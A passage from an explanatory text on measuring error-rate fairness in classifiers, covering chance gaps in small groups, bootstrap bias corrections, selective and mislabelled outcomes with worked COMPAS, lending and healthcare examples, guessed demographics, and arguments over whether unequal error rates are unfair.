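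Whatever the population, the four counts for each group are the most useful figures to publish. Readers can calculate every rate from them, including rates the organisation did not choose, as the Amsterdam figures show. If the base rates later change and the error rates do not, readers can also work out the new PPVs. Publishing the number of people at each score, with their outcomes, also lets readers check calibration and see what would happen if more low-risk people entered the sample. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the four counts for eight ways of dividing the applicants, on the training and test data, the later test and the pilot, before and after reweighting. It did not release anybody's record, so privacy is not a strong reason to withhold such tables when the groups are large.

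The counts need to come with the dates they cover and the rules for inclusion, given separately for people with positive and negative outcomes. ProPublica published its data and code, which allowed Barenstein to find the mistake, but only three years later. A table of the number of reoffenders and non-reoffenders assessed in each quarter would have revealed it immediately, because the last two quarters contained no non-reoffenders.

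## Chance differences when groups are small

Two groups' error rates can also differ by chance, because a dataset contains only some of the people a classifier might be used on. These differences shrink as the sample grows, unlike the systematic differences between populations in the previous section. But a group's TPR depends only on its members with a positive outcome, and even a large dataset can contain very few of them.

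Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 400 patients from group L and 40,000 from group M, and 10% of each group have the disease. The TPR is then based on 40 people in group L and 4,000 in group M. Suppose also that the model's true TPR, the one we would get from unlimited data, is 80% in both groups. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a TPR it is

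standard error = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of positives)

This gives 6.3 percentage points for group L and 0.6 for group M. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.4 points. In about 95% of samples, the measured gap will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or 12.5 points either way. The hospital could easily find a TPR of 70% in group L and 80% in group M even if the model works equally well for both.

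Testing more patients from group M would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from group L. To halve it, the hospital needs four times as many group L patients with the disease. The hospital can measure group L's FPR more precisely, because 360 of the group's patients are healthy. At an FPR of 20%, the standard error is only 2.1 points.

The COMPAS gaps are too large to be due to chance. The same formula gives a 95% interval of 18 to 25 points for the difference in FPR between Black and white defendants, and 16 to 23 points for the difference in TPR.

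### Why measured gaps are too large on average

If the hospital repeated its test many times, group L's TPR would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would average out to zero. But people usually report the size of a gap without its sign, so the errors don't cancel out. With a true gap of zero, the average reported size is about 0.8 standard errors, or 5 points. The bias is small when the true gap is large compared with the standard error. If the true gap were 10 points, the measured gap would average 10.3.

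Comparing more groups increases the bias, because it becomes more likely that one group's measured rate is far above its true rate by chance and another's is far below. The table shows the average difference between the highest and lowest measured rates when every group has a true TPR of 80%.

| Number of groups | Average largest gap, 40 positives per group | Average largest gap, 400 positives per group |
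|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 24 points | 7 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six measures of differences between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six measures were too high on average. The overestimate grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A company that compares a spam filter across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that the filter performs less evenly across languages when the true variation is the same. It might then retrain the filter to close a gap that does not exist, and make it less accurate for everyone.

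The bias is easiest to correct for the variance, which is the average squared distance of the groups' rates from their mean (with the sum divided by the number of groups minus one). On average,

measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

so we can subtract the last term. Suppose ten groups have 40 positives each, and their measured TPRs have a variance of 0.005, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7 points. The squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40 = 0.004. That leaves a true variance of about 0.001, or a standard deviation of 3 points. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced the correction in 1954 for a different purpose.

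The formula does not correct the largest gap between groups, which many toolkits report. An auditor can still simulate how large that gap would be if every group had the same underlying rate, as in the table above. Chance alone produces a largest gap of about 20 points among ten groups with 40 positives each.

### Intervals and the bootstrap

Reporting an interval along with the gap shows how uncertain the gap is. When no simple formula is available, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the gap, repeat both steps hundreds or thousands of times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

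The bootstrap can fail badly for measures that are biased upwards. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true rate of 80% in every group, and calculated bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% interval never included the true value of zero, even when they applied the correction to each bootstrap sample.

The reason is that the bootstrap adds a second layer of chance. The original sample has already scattered the groups' rates around their true values, and resampling scatters them again around those wrong values. This nearly doubles the variance due to chance, so subtracting it once is not enough. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract

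2 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n − rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n²

for each group of n people, averaged over the groups. With this double correction, the intervals included the true value in 99.7% of repetitions. When the groups' true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, the figure was 95%, compared with 68% for the single correction and 15% for none.

They also tried the method on the standard census dataset for predicting income. White people made up 86% of the test data, and the oldest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1%. The ordinary bootstrap showed clear differences in TPR by both race and age. With the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero.

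The bootstrap also fails in very small groups, because it can only reuse people who are already in the sample. If a group has five positives and the classifier detects all of them, every resample gives a TPR of 100%, so the estimate appears to have no uncertainty. Yet a classifier with a true TPR of 80% would detect all five about a third of the time.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compared the share of each group predicted to earn more than $50,000 with the share among everyone else. The figures below are 95% intervals for the difference, in percentage points. The last column uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about the possible rates and updates it with the data.

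| Group | Members | Standard formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The standard formula and the bootstrap give their narrowest intervals for the group with two members, even though it has the least data. All three methods agree for the largest group.

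### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues combine the standard formula and the Bayesian method in one procedure. They designed it mainly for demographic parity but extend it to equal opportunity, where it works as follows:

1. Count the positives the classifier detected and the positives it missed, both in the group and among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the gap in TPR and its 95% interval with the standard formula.
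3. If any count is below 30, start from the assumption that every TPR from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and use the counts to work out how likely each value is now. Draw many pairs of TPRs from the results, calculate the gap for each pair, and take the middle 95%.
4. Report the gap and the interval, and declare a violation if the interval excludes zero.

Suppose the model detects all five positives in a small group and 3,200 of the 4,000 positives among everyone else. The standard formula gives an interval for the difference in detection rates of about 19 to 21 points in the small group's favour. Because the small group has no missed positives, the test uses the Bayesian method instead. That interval runs from 26 points below everyone else to 20 points above, which includes zero, so the test finds no violation.

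The switch at 30 is a rule of thumb. On the census data, the number of violations hardly changed as the switching point varied from 10 to 1,000. The starting assumption matters more when a group is tiny. For the two girls, basing it on the training data narrowed the interval to between −24.0 and +1.4 points.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed limit of 10 points on the gap in positive predictions. They randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times. The gap for one small group exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, but the test never indicated a violation. In the census data, the test detected a gap for a large group even though the gap did not exceed the limit. The intervals for equal opportunity were wider than those for demographic parity because equal opportunity is calculated only from people with positive outcomes.

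Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect one, even if all of them get negative predictions. If the model gives half the population a negative prediction, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of ten where nine members get negative predictions.

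Testing many groups can also make chance differences look like real gaps. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from combinations of six characteristics, including ethnicity and nationality. If an auditor tested each group at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce about 130 false alarms. A stricter level would reduce that number but make real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

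Another approach multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, so that small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people most in need of protection. A gap of 70 points in a group that makes up 1% of the data would count as only 0.7 points. If the developer improved the data by collecting more on that group, and its share rose to 2%, the same gap would count as 1.4 points and the developer's result would look worse.

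### "No gap found" and "no gap"

When a test finds no significant gap, the groups may really have equal error rates, or the sample may be too small to tell. The confidence interval for the gap usually shows which. If the hospital measures a TPR of 80% in both groups, the interval runs from −12.5 to +12.5 points, which includes zero but also a 10-point disadvantage for group L. To conclude that any gap is smaller than 5 points, the hospital would need about 260 positives from group L instead of 40, and a measured gap of exactly zero.

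Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is an example of this problem. In ProPublica's published counts, the PPV is 3.8 points higher for Black defendants, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 8 points. The difference just misses statistical significance, but the data are as consistent with a gap of 7 points as with a gap of less than 1. In Barenstein's corrected file, the difference is 6 points, with an interval from about 2 to 10, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

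An auditor also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who considers it unfair until the data show that it is fair. Both set a minimum level of performance for every group. Suppose that minimum is a TPR of 75%. In group L, the model detects 32 of 40 positives, so the estimated TPR is 80%, with one-sided 95% limits of 70% and 90%. The optimist passes the model because the TPR could be as high as 90%, while the pessimist fails it because the TPR could be as low as 70%. Both would pass it for group M, where the limits are 79% and 81%.

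A developer with little data is more likely to pass the optimist's test and less likely to pass the pessimist's. The optimist's test may be reasonable for deciding whether to accuse someone of discrimination, but a hospital that wants to assure patients that a model works for them should use the pessimist's.

Neither version tests for equal opportunity, because a model with a TPR of 76% in one group and 95% in another could pass both. To test the gap, an auditor can choose the largest acceptable difference and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within it. The auditor has to judge how large a gap matters. A significance test cannot settle this, because in a large enough sample even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point will be statistically significant.

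### Variation from retraining

So far the test sample has varied while the classifier stayed the same. Retraining on different data also produces a different classifier, with its own true gap. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, studied both kinds of variation in eight datasets on subjects such as income, credit and health care. In one experiment they drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier on them and measured the gaps, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other they trained one classifier and measured its gaps on 10,000 different samples of 1,000 records.

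The gaps varied widely in both experiments, particularly in a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. Some of this variation is unavoidable with samples of 1,000. If the sample is split equally between two groups, and half of each group has a positive outcome, each TPR is based on 250 people. With a true TPR of 80% in both groups, the measured gap will vary by 7 points either way. If only 10% of each group has a positive outcome, the gap will vary by 16 points either way.

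Ehyaei and colleagues suggest instead reporting a worst case, the largest gap that could occur if people's features differed slightly from those in the sample. The result depends on how many people are close to the classifier's decision boundary, since a small change in their features would change their predictions. In tests on the home-equity data, the worst case was usually higher than the gap in the full dataset, as intended, so it is a cautious upper limit rather than an estimate of the gap. The method assumes that the recorded outcomes and groups are correct.

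In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already trained 101 models of the same type on different resamples of the COMPAS data and compared their predictions for the same defendants. The models split almost evenly on about a quarter of the defendants, so whether one of these defendants was predicted to reoffend depended on which model a court used.

The direction of the gap between groups can change too. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reports an experiment with 100,100 simple models, trained on 1,001 resamples for each of 100 ways of dividing the data. Some models had large gaps that disadvantaged one racial group and some had large gaps that disadvantaged the other, although small gaps were more common. A researcher who trains only a few models could therefore conclude that either group is disadvantaged. The experiment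 used new models trained on the COMPAS data rather than Northpointe's own scores, so it does not cast doubt on the gaps ProPublica found in those scores.

Cooper and colleagues go further and argue that much of the unfairness reported in earlier research came from relying on a few models. When they averaged over many models, the gaps in most standard datasets were small. For simple models trained on the COMPAS data, they report an average FPR of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants.

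These figures may understate the gap. In many of their tables for other datasets, the FPR and the false negative rate add up to the overall error rate. The usual rates would not, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the two. The tables must therefore give false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, as Amsterdam's measure does. If the COMPAS figures are of the same kind, the usual FPRs would be roughly 30% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants, going by the base rates in ProPublica's file, a gap of about 9 points instead of 2.

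A court also normally uses just one model, so defendants do not experience the average over many. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest letting many models vote and making no prediction when too few agree. This makes the decisions less arbitrary, but with one type of model it would leave almost half of the COMPAS defendants without a prediction. Somebody still has to decide those cases, and the error rates cover only the remaining defendants.

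### Why a gap closed in training can reopen

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on its training data may violate it on new people, partly because the developer has adjusted it to chance differences in the training sample. Suppose the hospital tries different thresholds for group L until that group's TPR matches group M's. With 40 positives, the measured gap could be zero while the true gap is 6 points in either direction. If the hospital then tests the model on a new sample of the same size, chance affects the result again, and the measured gap will typically be about 7 points.

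Another reason is that a flexible model can fit its training records almost perfectly, as Narla's random forests did. This leaves no gap in the training data for a constraint to correct, but the model may still make mistakes more often for one group when it is used on new people.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with and without penalties for differences between men and women. With every method, the differences were larger on new data than on the training data, especially when the training sample was small. With some penalties, this increase was twice as large as with ordinary training. A small difference on the training data can therefore be weaker evidence of a small difference on new data if the model was trained with a penalty.

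They also derived an upper limit on the average discrepancy. For equalized odds, it depends on the number of training records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as group L's 40 positives. With n records in that combination, changing one record changes their measure of the violation by at most 2/(n + 2), which is nearly 5 points when n is 40. The limit also rises with the amount of information the trained model contains about its particular training records. Adding records only from group M would not lower the limit.

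This suggests giving small groups more weight during training. Laakom and colleagues tried a simple version, making each training batch half men and half women, and tested it with demographic parity. With 2,500 training records, the gap on new data fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 with one method and from 9.8 to 0.8 with another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 with a third. For equalized odds, a developer would presumably need to balance all four combinations of group and outcome. Repeating the same 40 people more often would add no new information about their group.

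Setting aside records to check whether a gap has reopened makes the TPR estimate less precise for small groups. If the hospital uses 20 of group L's positives to choose the threshold and the other 20 to test it, the standard error of the TPR in the test rises from 6.3 to 8.9 points.

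## Missing outcomes and wrong labels

Collecting more records makes the estimate of an error-rate gap more precise, but it does not correct for missing or wrong outcomes. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because past decisions determine whose outcomes (labels) the records contain.

The lender cannot calculate the error rates of its own rule from such records. Everyone with a known outcome got a loan, so the records show a 100% approval rate both for people who repaid (the TPR) and for people who defaulted (the FPR). This is true in every group, however unequally the lender treats good borrowers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero. The lender can still calculate its PPV, the share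 of its borrowers who repay.

The lender that approves applicants who score 0.6 and refuses those who score 0.2 sees only that 300 of its borrowers in group C and 120 in group D repay. To calculate the TPRs of 75% and 43%, it also needs to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which is 100 in group C and 160 in group D. It can estimate these numbers from the score of 0.2, but it cannot check the score without lending to some of these people.

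### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most reliable solution is to approve some people at random. If the lender gives loans to a random 100 of the 800 people it would refuse in group D, about 20 will repay. It can then estimate that 160 of the 800 would have repaid, which gives the correct TPR. This requires only that the selection is random and that everyone selected takes the loan. But about 80 of the 100 will default, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the TPR of roughly 35% to 55%.

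Courts can sometimes estimate missing outcomes from differences in judges' release rates. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied bail in New York City, where judges released 72% of defendants. Suppose 28% of the people released by judges with a 70% release rate miss court or get rearrested, compared with 31% for judges with an 85% release rate. A straight line through these points reaches 34% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for all defendants. The same method can estimate how misconduct relates to race and to each feature a risk model uses.

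The method needs three assumptions. Courts must assign judges to similar cases more or less at random, and a judge must affect misconduct only through the decision to release. The trend must also continue beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly because no judge releases everyone.

Arnold and his co-authors found that an ordinary model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher, on average, than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by about 12.5%, but hardly changed this gap. The gap came mostly from inputs such as past felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants even when misconduct was the same. Removing the part of each input associated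 with race, with misconduct held fixed, eliminated the gap with little loss of accuracy. Even when the researchers ignored selection and built this adjustment from released defendants alone, the remaining gap was small and statistically insignificant. Missing outcomes can therefore affect accuracy much more than they affect a gap, at least where judges release most people.

If a lender has neither random approvals nor comparable decision-makers, it can calculate a range for the TPR from an assumption about the people it refused.

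| Share of refused applicants who would repay | TPR in group C | TPR in group D |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 37.5% to 100% | 13% to 100% |
| 10% to 30% | 66.7% to 85.7% | 33.3% to 60% |

Without an assumption about how many refused applicants would repay, the lender cannot tell which group has the higher TPR. If it assumes that between 10% and 30% would repay in each group, it can conclude that the TPR is at least 6.7 percentage points lower in group D.

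In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) calculated such ranges for 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, about a third of which led to a loan. They assumed that the default rate of applicants without a loan would be at least that of borrowers with the same recorded features, and at most a chosen multiple of it. If the two rates are equal, the credit score they tested has an AUC of 0.637. If the rate for applicants without a loan may be up to 1.5 times as high, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

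The effect on comparisons between groups depended on the measure. Among borrowers, the score's mean squared error was 24% higher for people with below-median incomes. This difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The AUCs of the two groups were already close, at 0.616 for the poorer group and 0.603 for the richer one, and allowing a factor of just 1.25 made it impossible to say which group the score ranked better. Reporting the factor at which a conclusion fails lets readers judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

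In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to test whether an algorithm is inefficient without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. If it fails the test, they can construct another that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap between them. Here the gap is the difference between the shares of each group marked positive, which do not depend on outcomes. For other measures, they assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, those with and without a known outcome have positive outcomes equally often. They also warn that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be too high, which matters because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate.

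A lender can also fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but the model's errors then affect the measured gap. Suppose the model predicts that 15% of the refused applicants in group D would repay, when 20% would. The lender then counts 120 missed good borrowers instead of 160, and the TPR appears to be 50% instead of 43%. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formula,

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e ÷ q)

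where r is the share of the group refused, e is how far the model overestimates the share of refused people who would repay, and q is the share of the whole group counted as good borrowers. In group D, r is 0.8, e is −0.05 and q is 0.24, which multiplies the TPR by 1.17.

An algorithm trained to close the measured gap may therefore do so by exploiting these errors, without treating good borrowers more equally. To prevent this, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's error from past borrowers who resemble the refused applicants, and encourage the algorithm to accept a wider range of people. In partly simulated tests, the results were comparable to those of an algorithm that had access to every outcome.

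### Residual unfairness

A developer who equalizes error rates on selected records can leave or create a gap among all applicants. Suppose groups P and Q each have 400 applicants who would repay, of whom 200 have high scores, 100 medium and 100 low. In the past, the lender approved everyone in group P but only people with high or medium scores in group Q. Its records therefore contain 400 borrowers who repaid from group P and 300 from group Q.

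| New classifier | TPR in the records, P / Q | TPR among all applicants, P / Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approves high and medium scores | 75% / 100% | 75% / 75% |
| Adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity in the records | 75% / 75% | 75% / 56% |

The first classifier already satisfies equal opportunity, but in the records it seems to favour group Q, which the old lender held to a stricter standard. The adjusted classifier therefore refuses 75 of group Q's good borrowers with medium scores.

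In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) worked out when this happens. After the adjustment, the TPR gap among all applicants equals one group's change in TPR from the records to the full population, minus the other group's change. Here the gap is 0 − (−19), or 19 points. Lenders usually prefer high scores in every group, so both TPRs tend to be lower in the full population. The group whose TPR falls further is worse off. In a simulated loan example, equalizing the TPRs in the records at any level from 58% to 95% left the underprivileged group at a disadvantage.

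If the lender kept records of the applications it refused, it can correct for the selection by giving more weight to borrowers who were unlikely to be approved. For example, a borrower whose features gave them a 20% chance of approval counts as five people. This works only if outcomes are missing at random, which may not be true if loan officers used impressions they did not record, or if safer applicants took better offers elsewhere. The method also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. It cannot help with group Q, because the records contain nobody from that group with a low score.

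Kallus and Zhou applied the method to "stop, question and frisk", a New York police programme of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the police records. They then reweighted the records to match the population of each precinct, and estimated that the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people in the city, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

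These figures depend on the strong assumption that people the police stop are otherwise like residents of the same race and precinct. This is unlikely to be quite true, because officers stop people who look suspicious to them, so the figures are only rough estimates of what would happen in the city.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

Even complete records can contain wrong outcomes. Suppose a positive outcome in the four-cell table means reoffending, and the police never arrest a quarter of group B's reoffenders, whatever their score. The records then count these 50 people as non-reoffenders.

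| Group B | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 120 |
| False negatives | 40 | 30 |
| False positives | 160 | 200 |
| True negatives | 640 | 650 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 23.5% |
| PPV | 50% | 37.5% |

The measured TPR does not change, because the police miss the same share of reoffenders among people with high scores as among people with low scores. The measured FPR rises because 40 of the hidden reoffenders have a high score and are counted as false positives. If group A's records are complete, its measured FPR is still 20%, so the data show a gap of 3.5 points even though the true FPRs are equal. A developer who closed the measured gap would make the true rates unequal.

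In general, if h is the share of recorded non-reoffenders who did in fact reoffend,

recorded FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × TPR of the hidden reoffenders

For group B, h is 50/850, or 5.9%. The false gap would remain even if the records were equally bad in both groups. If the police also missed a quarter of group A's reoffenders, h for group A would be 125/625, or 20%, and its recorded FPR would be 32%. The gap would grow to 8.5 points, and group A would now have the higher recorded FPR, because it has more reoffenders and so more of them would be missed.

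The recorded TPR also changes if the chance of arrest depends on the score. If all 50 hidden reoffenders had high scores, group B's recorded TPR would be 73%. If 40 of them had low scores, it would be 100%.

### Hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data

Nobody knows how many white defendants reoffended without being arrested, so Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how the COMPAS results would change for different numbers of such defendants. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were correct for Black defendants and that the police arrested no innocent people. They made no assumption about which white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, so their method gives a range for each rate.

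They also asked whether the gaps would disappear if both groups actually reoffended at the same rate. In ProPublica's published counts, which still include the surplus reoffenders, equal rates would require that 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended undetected. Their formulas then give the following rates.

| | FPR | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% |
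| White, if all 296 had low scores | 29.3% | 60.0% |
| White, if 52% had medium or high scores, like the recorded reoffenders | 16.3% | 47.7% |
| White, if all 296 had medium or high scores | 4.4% | 36.5% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.9% | 28.0% |

Both gaps in COMPAS's error rates remain in every case. Fogliato and colleagues prove that counting unrecorded white reoffenders cannot narrow both gaps at once, and under most assumptions about those reoffenders' scores, the disparities are larger than ProPublica reported. If they had the same scores as the recorded reoffenders, the gap in the false positive rate would grow from 21 to 29 percentage points. This is evidence against the common view that COMPAS's error rates differ between groups only because reoffending rates differ.

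Overturning ProPublica's finding would take an implausible amount of hidden reoffending. To close the gap in the false positive rate, about 710 white defendants with low scores would have to have reoffended undetected. The white reoffending rate would then be 68%, far above the 51% recorded for Black defendants. No number of hidden white reoffenders could close the gap in the false negative rate. Even if every white defendant with a medium or high score and no new arrest had reoffended, the white false negative rate would be 35%, still higher than the Black rate.

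Northpointe's side of the argument is much more fragile. In a statistical test, the races don't differ significantly in how often people with the same COMPAS score get rearrested. Adding 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would make the difference significant. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at each score could be hidden, 30 would be enough.

Hidden reoffenders can also make a miscalibrated score look better. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing records to build a risk score, which overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders relative to Black offenders. The difference would no longer be significant if 6.9% of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

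A sensitivity analysis shows which errors would matter, but not whether the data contain them. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that records alone cannot reveal this kind of bias, because a difference between groups in recorded outcomes might be real. Finding out whether it is may take expert review or a separate study.

Some methods flag labels that disagree with a model's predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests one on photographs of faces on which annotators had outlined the features. The outlines for one group were deliberately shrunk. When this was done to half of the group's images, the share of its labels that the method flagged rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the other group's share stayed around 3%. When all of the group's outlines were shrunk, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error.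 An arrest record that is biased throughout would presumably be just as hard to check this way.

### Proxy outcomes

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds for the recorded outcome but violate it for the outcome that matters. In the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019, an algorithm predicted patients' future healthcare costs to find those who needed extra care. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the algorithm gave Black patients lower need scores because less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups.

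Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each group are seriously ill, but only 160 of the ill white patients and 100 of the ill Black patients have high costs. If the algorithm selects exactly the people with high costs, its TPR measured against cost is 100% and its FPR is 0% in both groups. Measured against illness, its TPR is 80% for white patients and 50% for Black patients. Improving the cost predictions would not narrow this gap, because the algorithm already predicts high costs perfectly.

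Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, conclude that equalized odds suits people who believe the records accurately reflect the quality that matters. If that belief is correct, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds never makes the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions larger than the real gap between the groups. The classifier in the four-cell table marks 50% of group A and 32% of group B positive, an 18-point gap, while the recorded base rates are 30 points apart. If the groups were really equal and the records biased, no real difference would justify the 18-point gap, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels.

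When a model is trained on a proxy outcome, adding features can also make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, this person is also less likely to reoffend, but more likely to be rearrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

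Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions. The developer can calculate the relation to the proxy, but the relation to the true outcome usually depends on an assumption, because nobody has observed that outcome. The usual advice to give a model as much information as possible is therefore safe only when the labels are right.

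### Unknown or guessed group membership

Many organisations do not record their customers' race, so auditors guess it from information such as where people live. If the guesses are wrong at random, the measured gap is usually too small. Suppose two groups have the same number of good borrowers, with TPRs of 80% and 60%, and auditors guess correctly for 75% of the people in each group, regardless of the lender's decision. The measured TPRs are then 75% and 65%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

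In practice, errors in guessing people's race are rarely random. Suppose a lender has 1,000 good borrowers, of whom 800 are white and 200 are Black. All the white borrowers live in mostly white areas, while half the Black borrowers live in mostly white areas and half in mostly Black areas. An auditor guesses each borrower's race from their area. In both cases below, the true TPR is 80% for white borrowers and 65% for Black borrowers.

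| TPR for Black people in mostly white / mostly Black areas | Measured TPR, "white" / "Black" |
|---|---|
| 80% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| 50% / 80% | 76.7% / 80% |

The true gap is 15 points. The audit finds a gap twice as large in the first case and a small advantage for Black people in the second. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race also distorts regression-based audits, another common kind, because errors in the guesses are related to geography and income. It recommends treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

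Equal treatment of the guessed groups does not guarantee equal treatment of the real ones either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves this for demographic parity when the guess is each person's most likely group. In the extreme case where nobody's features make them more likely than not to belong to a minority, the guess puts everyone in the majority. Every classifier then passes, whichever criterion the auditor uses, because there is only one guessed group.

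*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops a method for calculating every result consistent with separate sources, so an auditor doesn't have to guess individuals' groups. Suppose a lender knows that it approved 40 of the 100 good borrowers in an area, and another source shows that 90 of the 100 belong to a minority. At most 10 of the approved people can be from outside the minority, so between 30 and 40 of the 90 minority borrowers got loans, a TPR of 33% to 44%. If only 20 of the 100 belonged to the minority, the TPR could be anything from 0% to 100%.

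Group data is sometimes incomplete because some people decline to answer. If people who distrust the lender after being refused a loan are less likely to state their race, the group's measured TPR will be too high. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests audits with answers missing both at random and not at random. It argues that auditors should also report how much their results vary between runs with complete data, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a change in the results comes from the missing answers or from ordinary variation between runs.

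## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

A court's risk score may flag a larger share of the harmless people in one group than in another, even when the records are complete and the outcomes are correct. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a gap wrongs anyone. The answer matters because closing the gap usually makes other people lose money, freedom or safety.

### The case for equal error rates

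Defenders of the criteria usually argue that decisions should depend on what a person does rather than on their group. Two people who would both repay a loan seem to have an equal claim to one. If lenders refuse good borrowers of one race more often, those borrowers are worse off than equally reliable people of another race.

The philosopher Michele Loi and his co-authors turn this into a general principle. They argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm because of a socially salient, morally arbitrary trait such as race. If repaying justifies getting a loan, this principle leads to equal opportunity. But if the lender's evidence about repayment justifies it, a single threshold on a good score satisfies the principle, whatever the error rates. Much of the dispute is about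 which of the two should count as the justification.

Hardt and colleagues also want the burden of uncertainty to fall on the lender, which can pay for better data, rather than on the applicants. But applicants still bear some of it, since 280 good borrowers in group E lost their loans when the lender corrected its predictions for groups E and F. The argument is more convincing when the decision-maker can absorb the loss itself, for instance by lending more to one group without lending less to the other.

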